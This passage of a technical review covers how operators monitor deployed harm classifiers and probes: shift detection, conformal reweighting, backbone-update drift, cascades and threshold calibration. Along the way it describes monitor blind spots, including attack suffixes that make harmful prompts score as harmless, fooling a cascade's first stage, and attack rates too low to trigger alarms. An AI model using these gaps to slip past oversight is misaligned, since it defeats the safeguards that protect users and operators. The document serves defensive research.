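Window size therefore determines which changes the test can detect. If students send 20% of the toy example's traffic, the underlying gap is about 0.17. With two samples of 100 scores, a gap must be about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level, so a window of that size could easily miss the change. With two samples of 500, a gap of only 0.09 is enough, but the operator waits longer to collect them.

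Repeating the test after every request makes a false alarm more likely, because each test can produce one. A common solution is to run the test on many streams without a shift, record the highest D in each, and set the threshold near the top of those values.

A KS test on scores misses any change that leaves the scores alone, such as a move from (−2, 0) to (−2, 10) in the toy example. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole activations instead. It starts with a measure of similarity between two activations,

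similarity = exp(−distance² / (2σ²))

which is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for distant ones. Designers often set σ to the median distance between reference activations. The statistic is then

MMD² = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the window − 2 × average similarity between the two

With σ = 2, benign activations in the toy example have an average similarity of 0.77 with each other. Activations with the same spread around (−2, 10) also have an average similarity of 0.77 with each other, but their average similarity to the benign group is almost 0, so MMD² is 1.54. For two samples from the same population, MMD² would average 0. To set a threshold, the designer can randomly split reference activations into two groups, compute MMD² between them, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times to see how large MMD² gets by chance.

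A designer can also train a classifier to tell stored training activations from recent traffic. If it does no better than chance on held-out examples, it has found no difference. If it does better, its output for an activation h gives an estimate of how much more common such activations have become:

density of h in traffic / density of h in training = (P(traffic) / P(training)) × (number of training examples / number of traffic examples)

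The first factor on the right is the classifier's odds, and the second corrects for unequal sample sizes. With samples of equal size, an output of 0.8 means odds of 4, so activations like h are about four times as common in traffic as in the training data. An operator can use this density ratio both to raise an alarm and to give old labelled examples the weight they would have in current traffic.

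### A test on deployed safety classifiers

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested these methods on four text classifiers, none of them a probe. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are fine-tuned text encoders with 86 million parameters each. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are guard models with 8 billion and 9 billion parameters, respectively.

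Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The shifted prompts were paraphrases of harmful requests, requests in Singlish (a Singaporean form of English mixed with other languages), long multi-turn texts, public jailbreaks, or harmful requests with optimised attack suffixes. There were 800 streams in total, with 20 random seeds and windows of 100 and 200 scores. A KS test compared the latest window with the first 100 or 200 scores of the same stream. Leong set the threshold at the 97th percentile of the highest D values in 50 streams without a shift.

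The test succeeded on 694 of the 800 streams, or 86.8%. Success meant raising the first alarm after the shift began and raising none on a matching stream without a shift. All 800 streams eventually triggered an alarm, so the 106 failures were all false alarms. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

Detection delay varied with both the classifier and the kind of shift. On DeBERTa, the test took 28 prompts on average to detect paraphrases and 37 to detect attack suffixes. On ShieldGemma, it took 86 for paraphrases and 28 for attack suffixes. An operator would therefore need to measure the delay separately for each classifier.

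These results don't show that the test can detect a failing classifier. The reference prompts were harmless and the shifted ones mostly harmful, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have jumped and triggered the alarm. Leong acknowledges that the experiment measured whether the test could detect a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Some of the shifts also weren't what their labels described. The software cut each text to 1,000 characters, so the classifiers received only the harmless beginning of 200 of the 300 long texts. GPT-4o refused to paraphrase some harmful requests, and its refusals ended up among the shifted prompts.

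Leong found the opposite problem in a small follow-up. It added 22 harmful prompts, with suffixes that had made DeBERTa score them as safe, to harmless streams. The KS test on DeBERTa's scores detected them in only 2 of 40 runs, because most of the scores looked like those of harmless prompts. Llama Guard gave most of the same prompts high scores, and the test on its scores detected them in 14 of 40 runs. Twenty-two prompts are too few to establish a detection rate, but any test on scores gets no signal from an attack that makes harmful prompts score like harmless ones.

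Leong also ran MMD on the classifiers' internal activations in 120 streams. MMD detected every shift in the first full window after the change, with false-alarm rates from 0% to 10% depending on the classifier. This suggests that the shifts were easy to detect in activation space, so the result is little evidence that MMD would detect subtler ones.

### False alarms and slow changes

The KS test's false-alarm rate was between 2.0% and 9.5% per 500-prompt stream, depending on the classifier. Even at 2%, a service that ran the test on all of its million daily requests would get about 40 false alarms a day.

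Mixed traffic makes false alarms more common. Leong built a harmless stream from five sources: safety-training prompts, assistant chats, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. With DeBERTa, the KS test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on this stream. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. Real traffic could be harder still, because Leong had removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing. Code made up only about 2% of what remained.

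Shifts that affect a small share of requests are hard to detect with any fixed window. In a simulation with DeBERTa-like scores, the KS test detected 80% of shifts only when at least 20% of the stream came from the shifted population. A cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which keeps a running total of how far scores exceed their expected level, reached the same detection rate with 4%, after about 930 prompts. But it is unclear how CUSUM behaves on mixed traffic, because its false-alarm rate reached 100% in one run and barely changed in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two. Even 4% is a large share for misuse. If one request in 1,000 is normally harmful, a tenfold increase in attacks would change only about 1% of the traffic.

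### Reusing old labels after a shift

After an alarm, an operator has unlabelled new traffic and labelled old examples. Conformal prediction uses the labelled examples to decide when a classifier's output is certain enough to act on. It gives each example a score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, and finds the value q such that about 90% of the scores are at most q. For a new input, it computes the same score for each possible label and keeps every label that scores at most q.

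Suppose q is 0.6. If a classifier gives a request a 0.7 probability of being harmful, the values are 0.3 for "harmful" and 0.7 for "safe", so only "harmful" stays in the set. If the probability is 0.5, both labels stay and the method abstains. It also abstains if neither label stays. When old and new inputs come from the same population, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of inputs whose set contains the correct label.

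A shift breaks this guarantee. Weighted conformal prediction weights each old example by its density ratio when computing q, so that examples resembling current traffic count for more. This restores the guarantee under covariate shift if the ratios are accurate.

In Leong's experiment, the ratios were useless for three of the four classifiers. The activations had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, but there were only 300 labelled examples. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate two samples perfectly, even if they come from the same population. The classifier trained to recognise traffic therefore gave each labelled example a probability near 0 of coming from traffic. Leong had limited the ratios to between 0.1 and 10 for stability, so nearly every example got the same weight of 0.1, which left q almost unchanged.

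A standard diagnostic made this failure easy to miss. The effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

and it normally falls when a few examples dominate the result. Equal weights produced the maximum of 300, which usually looks healthy.

A control with no shift supports this explanation. Leong randomly split one set of harmless prompts into two groups and trained a classifier to tell them apart using Text-Moderation's activations. The classifier was 94% accurate on its training examples, but its AUROC on held-out ones was 0.53, close to chance. The high training accuracy came from having too few examples for so many activation dimensions.

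Keeping only the 32 directions in which the activations varied most raised Llama Guard's coverage on the jailbreak streams from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma's from 69.0% to 89.5%, close to the 90% target. ShieldGemma's ratios collapsed again with 64 directions, and both models' ratios collapsed with 128. Leong did not measure the recovery on other kinds of shift.

The method could also have restored coverage mostly by abstaining more, which would make the higher coverage less useful. A set containing both labels always counts as correct, and Leong did not record how often the method produced one. The examples from before the shift were all harmless, while every example after it was labeled harmful. Reweighting harmless examples can't show how a classifier treats harmful ones, and the theory behind the method doesn't cover such a change.

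### When the prompts stay the same and the activations move

A provider can change a probe's inputs by updating the language model, even if the users stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect on linear harm probes in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained each probe on one version of a model, set its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, and then applied the unchanged probe and threshold to the next version. Because the prompts were the same before and after, any change in the scores came from the update. Their main results cover 18 cases from 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters.

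The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. The table shows the largest change in each direction.

| Update | Training data | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.9170 to 0.9112 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | Fell to about 1/18 | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.9776 to 0.9733 |

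The first update would have overwhelmed reviewers with false alarms. The second is more dangerous because recall fell by half while false alarms nearly disappeared, so an operator could mistake the change for an improvement. In both cases the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases, so a check based on it would have missed all these failures.

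It is less clear how often routine updates cause this. Eight of the ten large increases came from a first group of nine cases, mostly updates that turned a base model into one that follows instructions. The second group consisted of updates to instruction-tuned models and steps in their training, which are closer to what a provider would do to a running service. In that group, two cases failed by flagging too much and one by flagging too little. But the researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results.

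Safety training may raise the false-positive rate more than general instruction training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer rose to 21 times its target. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, it was 1.6 times the target. One possible reason is that safety training moved harmless prompts in the direction the probe uses to detect harm. Each result comes from a single training run.

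### Estimating the damage from two numbers

Shire and Kim found that two numbers account for most of the change in the false-positive rate: the mean and standard deviation of the scores on harmless prompts. Their two-moment model takes each score s from before the update and maps it to

new mean + (s − old mean) × (new standard deviation / old standard deviation)

then counts how many mapped scores reach the threshold. In 63 combinations of update and layer, for which they had recorded their predictions in advance, the modelled change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one 90.5% of the time. Using the change in mean alone reduced this to 73.0%. Many of those false-positive rates had barely moved, however. Among the 22 that had, the two-moment model was within the same factor 77.3% of the time.

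The model explains damage after the fact, since it uses the same prompts on which the researchers measured the false-positive rate. For a practical check, they computed the means and standard deviations on a separate set of stored harmless prompts, run through the old and new models, and assumed that the scores follow a normal distribution. If T is the threshold before the sigmoid, the estimated change is

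ratio = P(normal score ≥ T after the update) / P(normal score ≥ T before the update)

The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. It needs no new labels.

In the toy example, benign scores have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and T is 0.33, which gives a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose an update moves the mean to −1.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2. The estimated rate becomes 6.4%, so the check raises an alarm. The change in mean alone would have raised it to 3.4%.

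Shire and Kim compared this check with others on 156 combinations of update and layer. They counted a combination as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half.

| Check after the update | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate from two moments | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
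| KS test on stored prompts' scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Rule based on AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |

The KS test flagged the most damage, but it also flagged nearly half of the harmless updates. It responds to any change in the scores, including changes too small or too far from the threshold to matter. If an update raised every score in the toy example by 0.2, a KS test with 1,000 prompts in each sample would detect the change at the 5% level, even though the false-positive rate would rise only from 1% to 1.7%.

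Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the two-moment estimate. Neither is exact, partly because only about ten of 1,000 harmless prompts score above a 1% threshold. Both checks measure only false alarms, so an operator needs labelled harmful prompts to measure a loss of recall. They also require running the same prompts through both models, which is possible after an update but not when users start asking for different things.

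### Prompt drift among real users

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) examines how much real prompts change and whether the size of the change predicts a loss of quality in chat models' answers. It does not study harm classification. Its LENS framework uses WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI models, and divides the prompts by month, type of user and location.

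One study fine-tuned three language models on 27 sets of prompts and answers, producing 81 models, and tested them in 192 settings where the test prompts came from a different period, user group or place than the training prompts. In each setting, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with those of an "oracle", a copy fine-tuned on data from the test population. The study measured shift with several scores, including MAUVE, which compares the embeddings of two collections of text. MAUVE is close to 1 for similar collections and close to 0 for very different ones. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

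| What changed | Average MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The size of the shift poorly predicted the loss in performance across these categories. User groups differed the least according to MAUVE, yet models trained on one group nearly always performed worse when tested on another. For shifts over time, however, both the shift and the performance loss increased with the time between training and testing.

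The design probably explains part of the contrast. In the comparisons over time, the oracle trained on a sample of all prompts up to the test month, including earlier months that the other model had also drawn on. The oracles for user groups and locations trained on a separate population. The two models therefore had more similar training data in the comparisons over time, which would make their answers closer in quality.

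A harm probe could be much less sensitive to these changes, since a request for malware is harmful whoever sends it. GPT-4o's preferences are also an imperfect measure of quality, as Seegmiller and Preum acknowledge. Still, the study suggests that an operator should check performance separately for new groups of users, even when a shift score looks modest.

### From a shift alarm to an error estimate

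An alarm shows that traffic has changed, but knowing whether the probe now makes more errors requires some correct labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small number of correct labels with a large number of automatic ones. For a harm probe, human reviewers could provide the correct labels and a guard model the automatic ones. The basic estimate is

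error rate = error rate on unlabelled traffic, judged by automatic labels + (true error rate on the reviewed sample − error rate on the same sample, judged by automatic labels)

Suppose a guard model labels 1,500 requests, and by those labels the probe is wrong on 6%. Reviewers label another 100 requests and find the probe wrong on 9%, while the guard model's labels for the same 100 give 5%. The guard model understates the error rate by 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 6% + 4% = 10%.

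This estimate is unbiased as long as the reviewed requests are a random sample of the same traffic, even if the automatic labels are bad. Better automatic labels make it more precise. If the guard model's verdicts on the probe differ from the reviewers' on 6 of the 100 requests, the standard error is about 2.5 points, compared with 2.9 for the reviewed sample alone. The full method also multiplies both automatic terms by a weight learned from past data, so it relies less on a poor labeller.

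The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance. These bounds hold at every step simultaneously, so an operator can check continuously without raising the chance of a false alarm above the chosen limit. In most of the experiments, that limit was a fairly loose 25% over the whole monitoring period.

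Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one correct label and 15 unlabelled inputs per step, but not on harm probes. In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder after step 200, and its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 when it used correct labels alone. In a test with increasingly noisy images, error passed the limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 with correct labels alone, and a method using no correct labels raised no alarm. On the language model task, the average alarm came at step 509 when the automatic labeller was a model with 3 billion parameters and at step 450 when it was GPT-4.1.

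Because the monitor averages over the whole period since deployment, a long stretch of good performance can hide a new problem. If the error rate were 2% for 10,000 steps and then jumped to 20%, the average would take about 3,850 more steps to pass 7%.

Rare attacks are harder to monitor this way. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a probe with 90% recall begins missing every attack, its overall error rate rises by only 0.09 percentage points, which is far too small a change for this monitor to detect. An operator could use the monitor to track false alarms, but tracking missed attacks would require a sample with a much higher proportion of harmful requests than ordinary traffic.

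## Setting thresholds and handling flagged inputs

An OOD flag means the operator shouldn't rely on the probe's score, but it doesn't indicate whether the request is harmful. The operator still has four main options for handling the request, which differ in who bears the consequences of a mistake.

| Action | If the request is harmless | If the request is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The user loses a legitimate answer | The attacker gets nothing |
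| Allow and log | The user gets an answer but loses some privacy | Victims bear the harm, and the operator may find the attacker later |
| Escalate | The operator pays for a second check, and the user may wait | The result depends on whether the second check recognises the harm |
| Queue for labelling | A reviewer spends time on it | The label comes too late for this request but can improve the probe |

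An operator can combine several responses to flagged requests, for example by escalating all of them and queuing a sample for labelling. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* suggests blocking the response or reporting the conversation to the developer. Blocking is hardest on users whose requests are unusual for innocent reasons, such as those who write in a language missing from the probe's training data.

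### Two-stage classifiers

A two-stage classifier, or cascade, is an established way to escalate requests. The first stage uses little compute and decides which requests go to a second stage that uses much more. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested cascades at Anthropic on prompts seeking help with biological weapons (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). Their first stage treated every prompt that scored below a threshold as harmless and sent the rest to a fine-tuned classifier as large as the model answering users.

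They calculated the cost as

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage sends on. They left out harmful prompts because these are rare in real traffic. The true costs are confidential, so they assumed that a moving-average probe costs 0.1% as much as the full model. If the probe sends on 5% of harmless prompts, the cascade costs 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% of what it would cost to run the second stage on everything.

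The moving-average probe alone performed about as well as separate classifiers that used 2% to 9% of the full model's compute. Using the probe as the first stage of a cascade cut the system's compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. Some cascades did slightly better than the second stage alone, probably because the two stages made different mistakes and the probe screened out some of the second stage's false alarms.

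Cunningham and colleagues warn that if an attacker gets the first stage to classify a prompt as safe with high confidence, the prompt never reaches the second. Their tests couldn't show how easy it is to fool the first stage this way, because the human attackers who wrote some of the test prompts had been trying to beat other classifiers.

A later Anthropic system did face direct attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built a cascade of two language models, the first using about a third as much compute as the second. The first model escalated about 10% of traffic, which would be far too much if every flag meant a refusal. It ran on all traffic, so it accounted for about 77% of the total compute.

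They then used a linear probe as the first stage and combined another probe with the second-stage classifier. The new system used an eighth as much compute as the previous cascade and less than a fortieth as much as running a single large classifier on every exchange. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a shadow deployment, where it scored the traffic without acting on it. People spent over 1,700 hours attacking the system, and none found a technique that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

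Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds in their cascade for Gemini. The cascade uses the probe's decision when the score is very low or very high, and sends requests with scores in between to a prompted language model. To choose the thresholds, they started with a policy that sends every request to the language model. They then moved requests to the probe from both ends of the score range, beginning with those that added the least error per language model call avoided.

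With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. Used alone, the selected probe had an error of 2.64% and Flash had an error of 2.04%. The cascade's error was lowest when it sent 8% of requests to Flash, although an appendix gives the share at that point as about 3%. Sending more increased the error because the probe correctly classified some clear cases that Flash got wrong. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

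### Errors that never reach the second stage

Neither the 2025 Anthropic cascade nor the Gemini cascade uses an OOD score. Both use only the probe's score to decide which inputs to escalate, so a confident mistake can go unchecked. Neither cascade rechecks confident misses. Only the Anthropic cascade rechecks confident false alarms, because it escalates every high-scoring input.

In the toy example, a one-sided cascade escalates every score above 0.2, while a two-threshold cascade escalates scores between 0.2 and 0.8 and blocks anything higher. The last column shows what an OOD flag would add to the two-threshold cascade if it flagged inputs at a distance of more than about 3 from the nearest class mean.

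| Input | Probe score | Distance to nearest class | One-sided | Two thresholds | Two thresholds + OOD flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at (−2, 10) | 0.12 | 20 | Allow | Allow | Escalate |
| Unfamiliar input at (8, 0) | 0.9997 | 6 | Escalate | Block | Escalate |
| Student's question at (1, 0) | 0.73 | 1 | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate |
| Student's question at (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0 | Escalate | Block | Block |

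Lowering the one-sided threshold would be an inefficient way to catch attacks like the first one, because their probe scores are distributed like those of benign inputs. Escalating 10% of benign traffic would catch only 10% of these attacks. The flag does not change how the students' questions are handled.

Kramár and colleagues note that a more sophisticated system could learn from an input's features whether to escalate it, but would need more training. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) studies the related question of whether escalation based on a small model's confidence still works when inputs are corrupted.

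### Is the second stage any better?

Escalating an error helps only if the second stage gets the request right. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) therefore estimates the probability that the small model is wrong and the large one is right, instead of just the small model's uncertainty. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves that the best rule for a two-model cascade depends on both models' confidence, but finds that the first model's confidence is often enough in practice. An OOD score is based only on the first stage's training data, so it doesn't measure whether the second stage is likely to be right.

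The error rates of Kramár and colleagues' selected probe (the rolling-window probe) and Gemini 2.5 Flash show why this matters.

| Input | Probe wrong, % | Flash wrong, % |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46 | 20.65 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Attacks in long prompts | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Benign security questions | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Benign multi-turn security conversations | 11.48 | 19.67 |

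Flash missed about half as many rewritten attacks as the probe but twice as many attacks in long prompts. An OOD score would probably flag the long prompts, because the probe's training data contained none. If the system then used Flash's answer instead of the probe's, it could catch fewer attacks than before.

An operator worried mainly about missed attacks can avoid this by applying the OOD flag only to requests that the probe would allow. The second stage can then add detections but can't overturn the probe's correct ones. It will also add false alarms, especially on security questions, where Flash was wrong about twice as often as the probe.

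### The cost of an OOD flag

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the probe misses 100 of those. The operator adds an OOD flag that escalates 1% of requests, or about 10,000 a day. If these include 45 of the 100 missed attacks, about 1 escalation in 220 catches an attack the probe missed, provided the second stage recognises it.

Catching 45 is optimistic. In MOOD, adding both OOD scores to the guard model caught 44% of the jailbreaks it had missed, but only about 12% of missed failures on average across the seven unseen sets. At 12%, about 1 in 830 escalations would be a harmful input that would otherwise have been missed.

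The second stage has to start with an automatic check, because reviewing 10,000 escalated requests by hand at two minutes each would take 333 hours a day. Running a guard model on these requests takes only 1% of the compute needed to run it on all traffic. Suppose the guard model recognises 36 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless escalations. Reviewers then see about 136 requests a day, of which more than a quarter are attacks. If the guard model, like the probe, is unreliable on unusual inputs and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless escalations, reviewers see about 1,030 requests a day, of which 3.5% are attacks.

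Blocking every flagged request would stop the 45 attacks but also 9,955 harmless requests. That makes sense only if a missed attack is at least 221 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Some operators might accept that ratio for help with biological weapons, but few would for mild policy violations.

Kramár and colleagues give the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate. On this invented traffic, a one-point rise in the false-positive rate means almost 10,000 more false alarms, while a one-point fall in recall means 10 more missed attacks. Each individual missed attack therefore counts about 100 times as much as each false alarm, which still isn't enough to justify blocking every input flagged as OOD.

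A new group of users can generate more escalations than these plans allow for. Suppose speakers of a new language begin to send 20,000 requests a day, or 2% of the traffic. On Swahili, MOOD measured a flag rate of 98.4% before adding 20 examples and 7.6% after. At those rates, the 20,000 requests would generate 19,680 escalations a day before the examples were added and 1,520 after. At the higher rate, the daily total would be 29,480, including 9,800 from everyone else.

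If the second stage can handle only 10,000 flagged requests a day, the operator has to choose which ones to check. Checking a random 10,000 would reduce the expected number of attacks checked from 45 to about 15, assuming none are in the new language. Checking the requests with the highest OOD scores first could be worse, because requests in the new language might take up all the capacity. A separate limit for each language or cluster of similar requests would prevent that, and would make it harder for an attacker to use up the capacity by sending many strange but harmless requests.

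### Fixing thresholds in advance

An operator normally sets each threshold on benign traffic, which should include the languages, formats and products that the monitor will face. The sample also needs to be large enough to estimate the false-positive rate accurately. A 1% rate on 1,000 benign examples is based on only 10 false positives, and the true rate is about as likely to be above 1% as below it.

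Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses a stricter rule, choosing the lowest threshold that gives 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate is within the budget. Gao fixes this threshold before looking at any test results. With 1,000 benign examples and a 1% budget, the threshold is the fifth-highest score instead of just below the tenth.

The rule also gives a minimum sample size. The highest threshold the data can support is the top benign score. If the true false-positive rate at some score is α, the chance that all m benign examples fall at or below it is (1 − α)^m. Requiring this chance to be at most 5% gives

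m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

| False-positive budget | Benign examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are the minimums for setting any threshold, and a threshold set at the highest benign score may catch few attacks. The examples must also be independent, so ten versions of one request count as one. With too few examples, the rule sets no threshold and the monitor never raises an alarm. This happened with a probe for predicting task failures by a web-browsing agent, which had an AUROC of 0.874 but only 23 independent benign examples. Gao warns against reporting such a result as a false-positive rate of zero.

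Even a carefully set threshold can fail when the traffic changes. In another experiment, Gao's probes predicted whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions planted in the output of one of its tools. These aren't harm probes, but the calibration problem is the same. With 100 benign calibration cases, the 10% limit on false alarms put the threshold at the fifth-highest score. On test cases, the false-alarm rate was 18.7% for the probe and 20.0% for a version that also used text features. If the test cases had come from the same population as the calibration cases, the probability of a rate as high as the probe's would have been only about 0.2%.

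A high AUROC didn't guarantee a useful threshold either. Another probe in that experiment, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922. But at the threshold fixed for a 5% budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions. Gao considers the test too small because it fell short of the 40 cases required in advance, but catching none of 38 is still a poor result.

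Fixing a threshold before testing prevents an operator from tuning it to the test data. The operator should still recalibrate after a model update or a change in traffic, and then test the new threshold on fresh data.

### Groups of users and combinations of flags

A probe can have a low overall false-positive rate but a very high one in a small group. If one language makes up 2% of benign traffic and the probe flags 30% of that language's traffic but only 0.4% of everything else, the overall rate is still about 1%. In Gao's agent experiment, a monitor that read only text had an overall false-alarm rate of 2.7% at the 5% budget, but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging tool Slack. Both rates come from the same two false alarms, which are enough to illustrate the problem but too few to measure it reliably.

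Separate thresholds for each language or input type can fix this. They require more data, since a 1% budget in each of 20 languages needs at least 5,980 benign examples under Gao's rule. They can also create a loophole. If the probe gives high scores to harmless requests in one language, that language needs a higher threshold, and attackers may learn to translate their requests into it. Operators should therefore check both recall and false alarms in each group, and retrain the probe where no threshold makes both acceptable.

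Adding an OOD flag to a probe raises the combined false-positive rate. If each flags 1% of benign requests, together they flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how much they overlap. If they are independent, the rate is

1 − (1 − 0.01)² = 1.99%

To keep the total false-alarm rate within 1%, the operator can limit each flag to 0.5% or set both thresholds together on the same benign examples. The second approach leaves less of the 1% unused when some benign inputs trigger both flags. If a probe flag blocks a request but an OOD flag only escalates it, the two don't need to share a limit, because their false alarms have very different consequences.

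False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks. Gao calculates that a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate per check would raise at least one false alarm in 40.1% of harmless tasks with ten independent checks. Successive turns of a conversation are rarely independent, so the real figure may be lower. If one alarm stops a conversation, the operator should set the threshold using the highest score in each benign conversation rather than the scores of individual turns.

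### Sampling the traffic that nobody flagged

To find attacks that both the probe and the OOD flag miss, the operator needs to label a random sample of unflagged traffic. In the invented service, about 980,000 requests a day trigger neither flag, and 55 of them (about 1 in 18,000) are harmful. Reviewers who label a random 1,000 of these unflagged requests a day would find one missed attack about every 18 days.

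A small sample can therefore rule out only large failures. If reviewers find no attacks in a sample of 1,000 unflagged requests, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of unflagged requests are harmful, but that could still mean up to about 2,900 harmful requests a day. Reviewers could use such a sample to quickly discover that the probe was missing many attacks in a new format, but not to tell whether the OOD flag was catching 45 or 12 of the attacks the probe missed each day.

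Running the guard model on a random tenth of unflagged traffic would make missed attacks easier to find, because reviewers would need to check only the inputs it flags. That sample would contain five or six missed attacks a day. This would require about ten times as much computation as the OOD escalations, and it would still miss any attack that the guard model also fails to flag. The operator therefore also needs people to label a smaller, unfiltered random sample.
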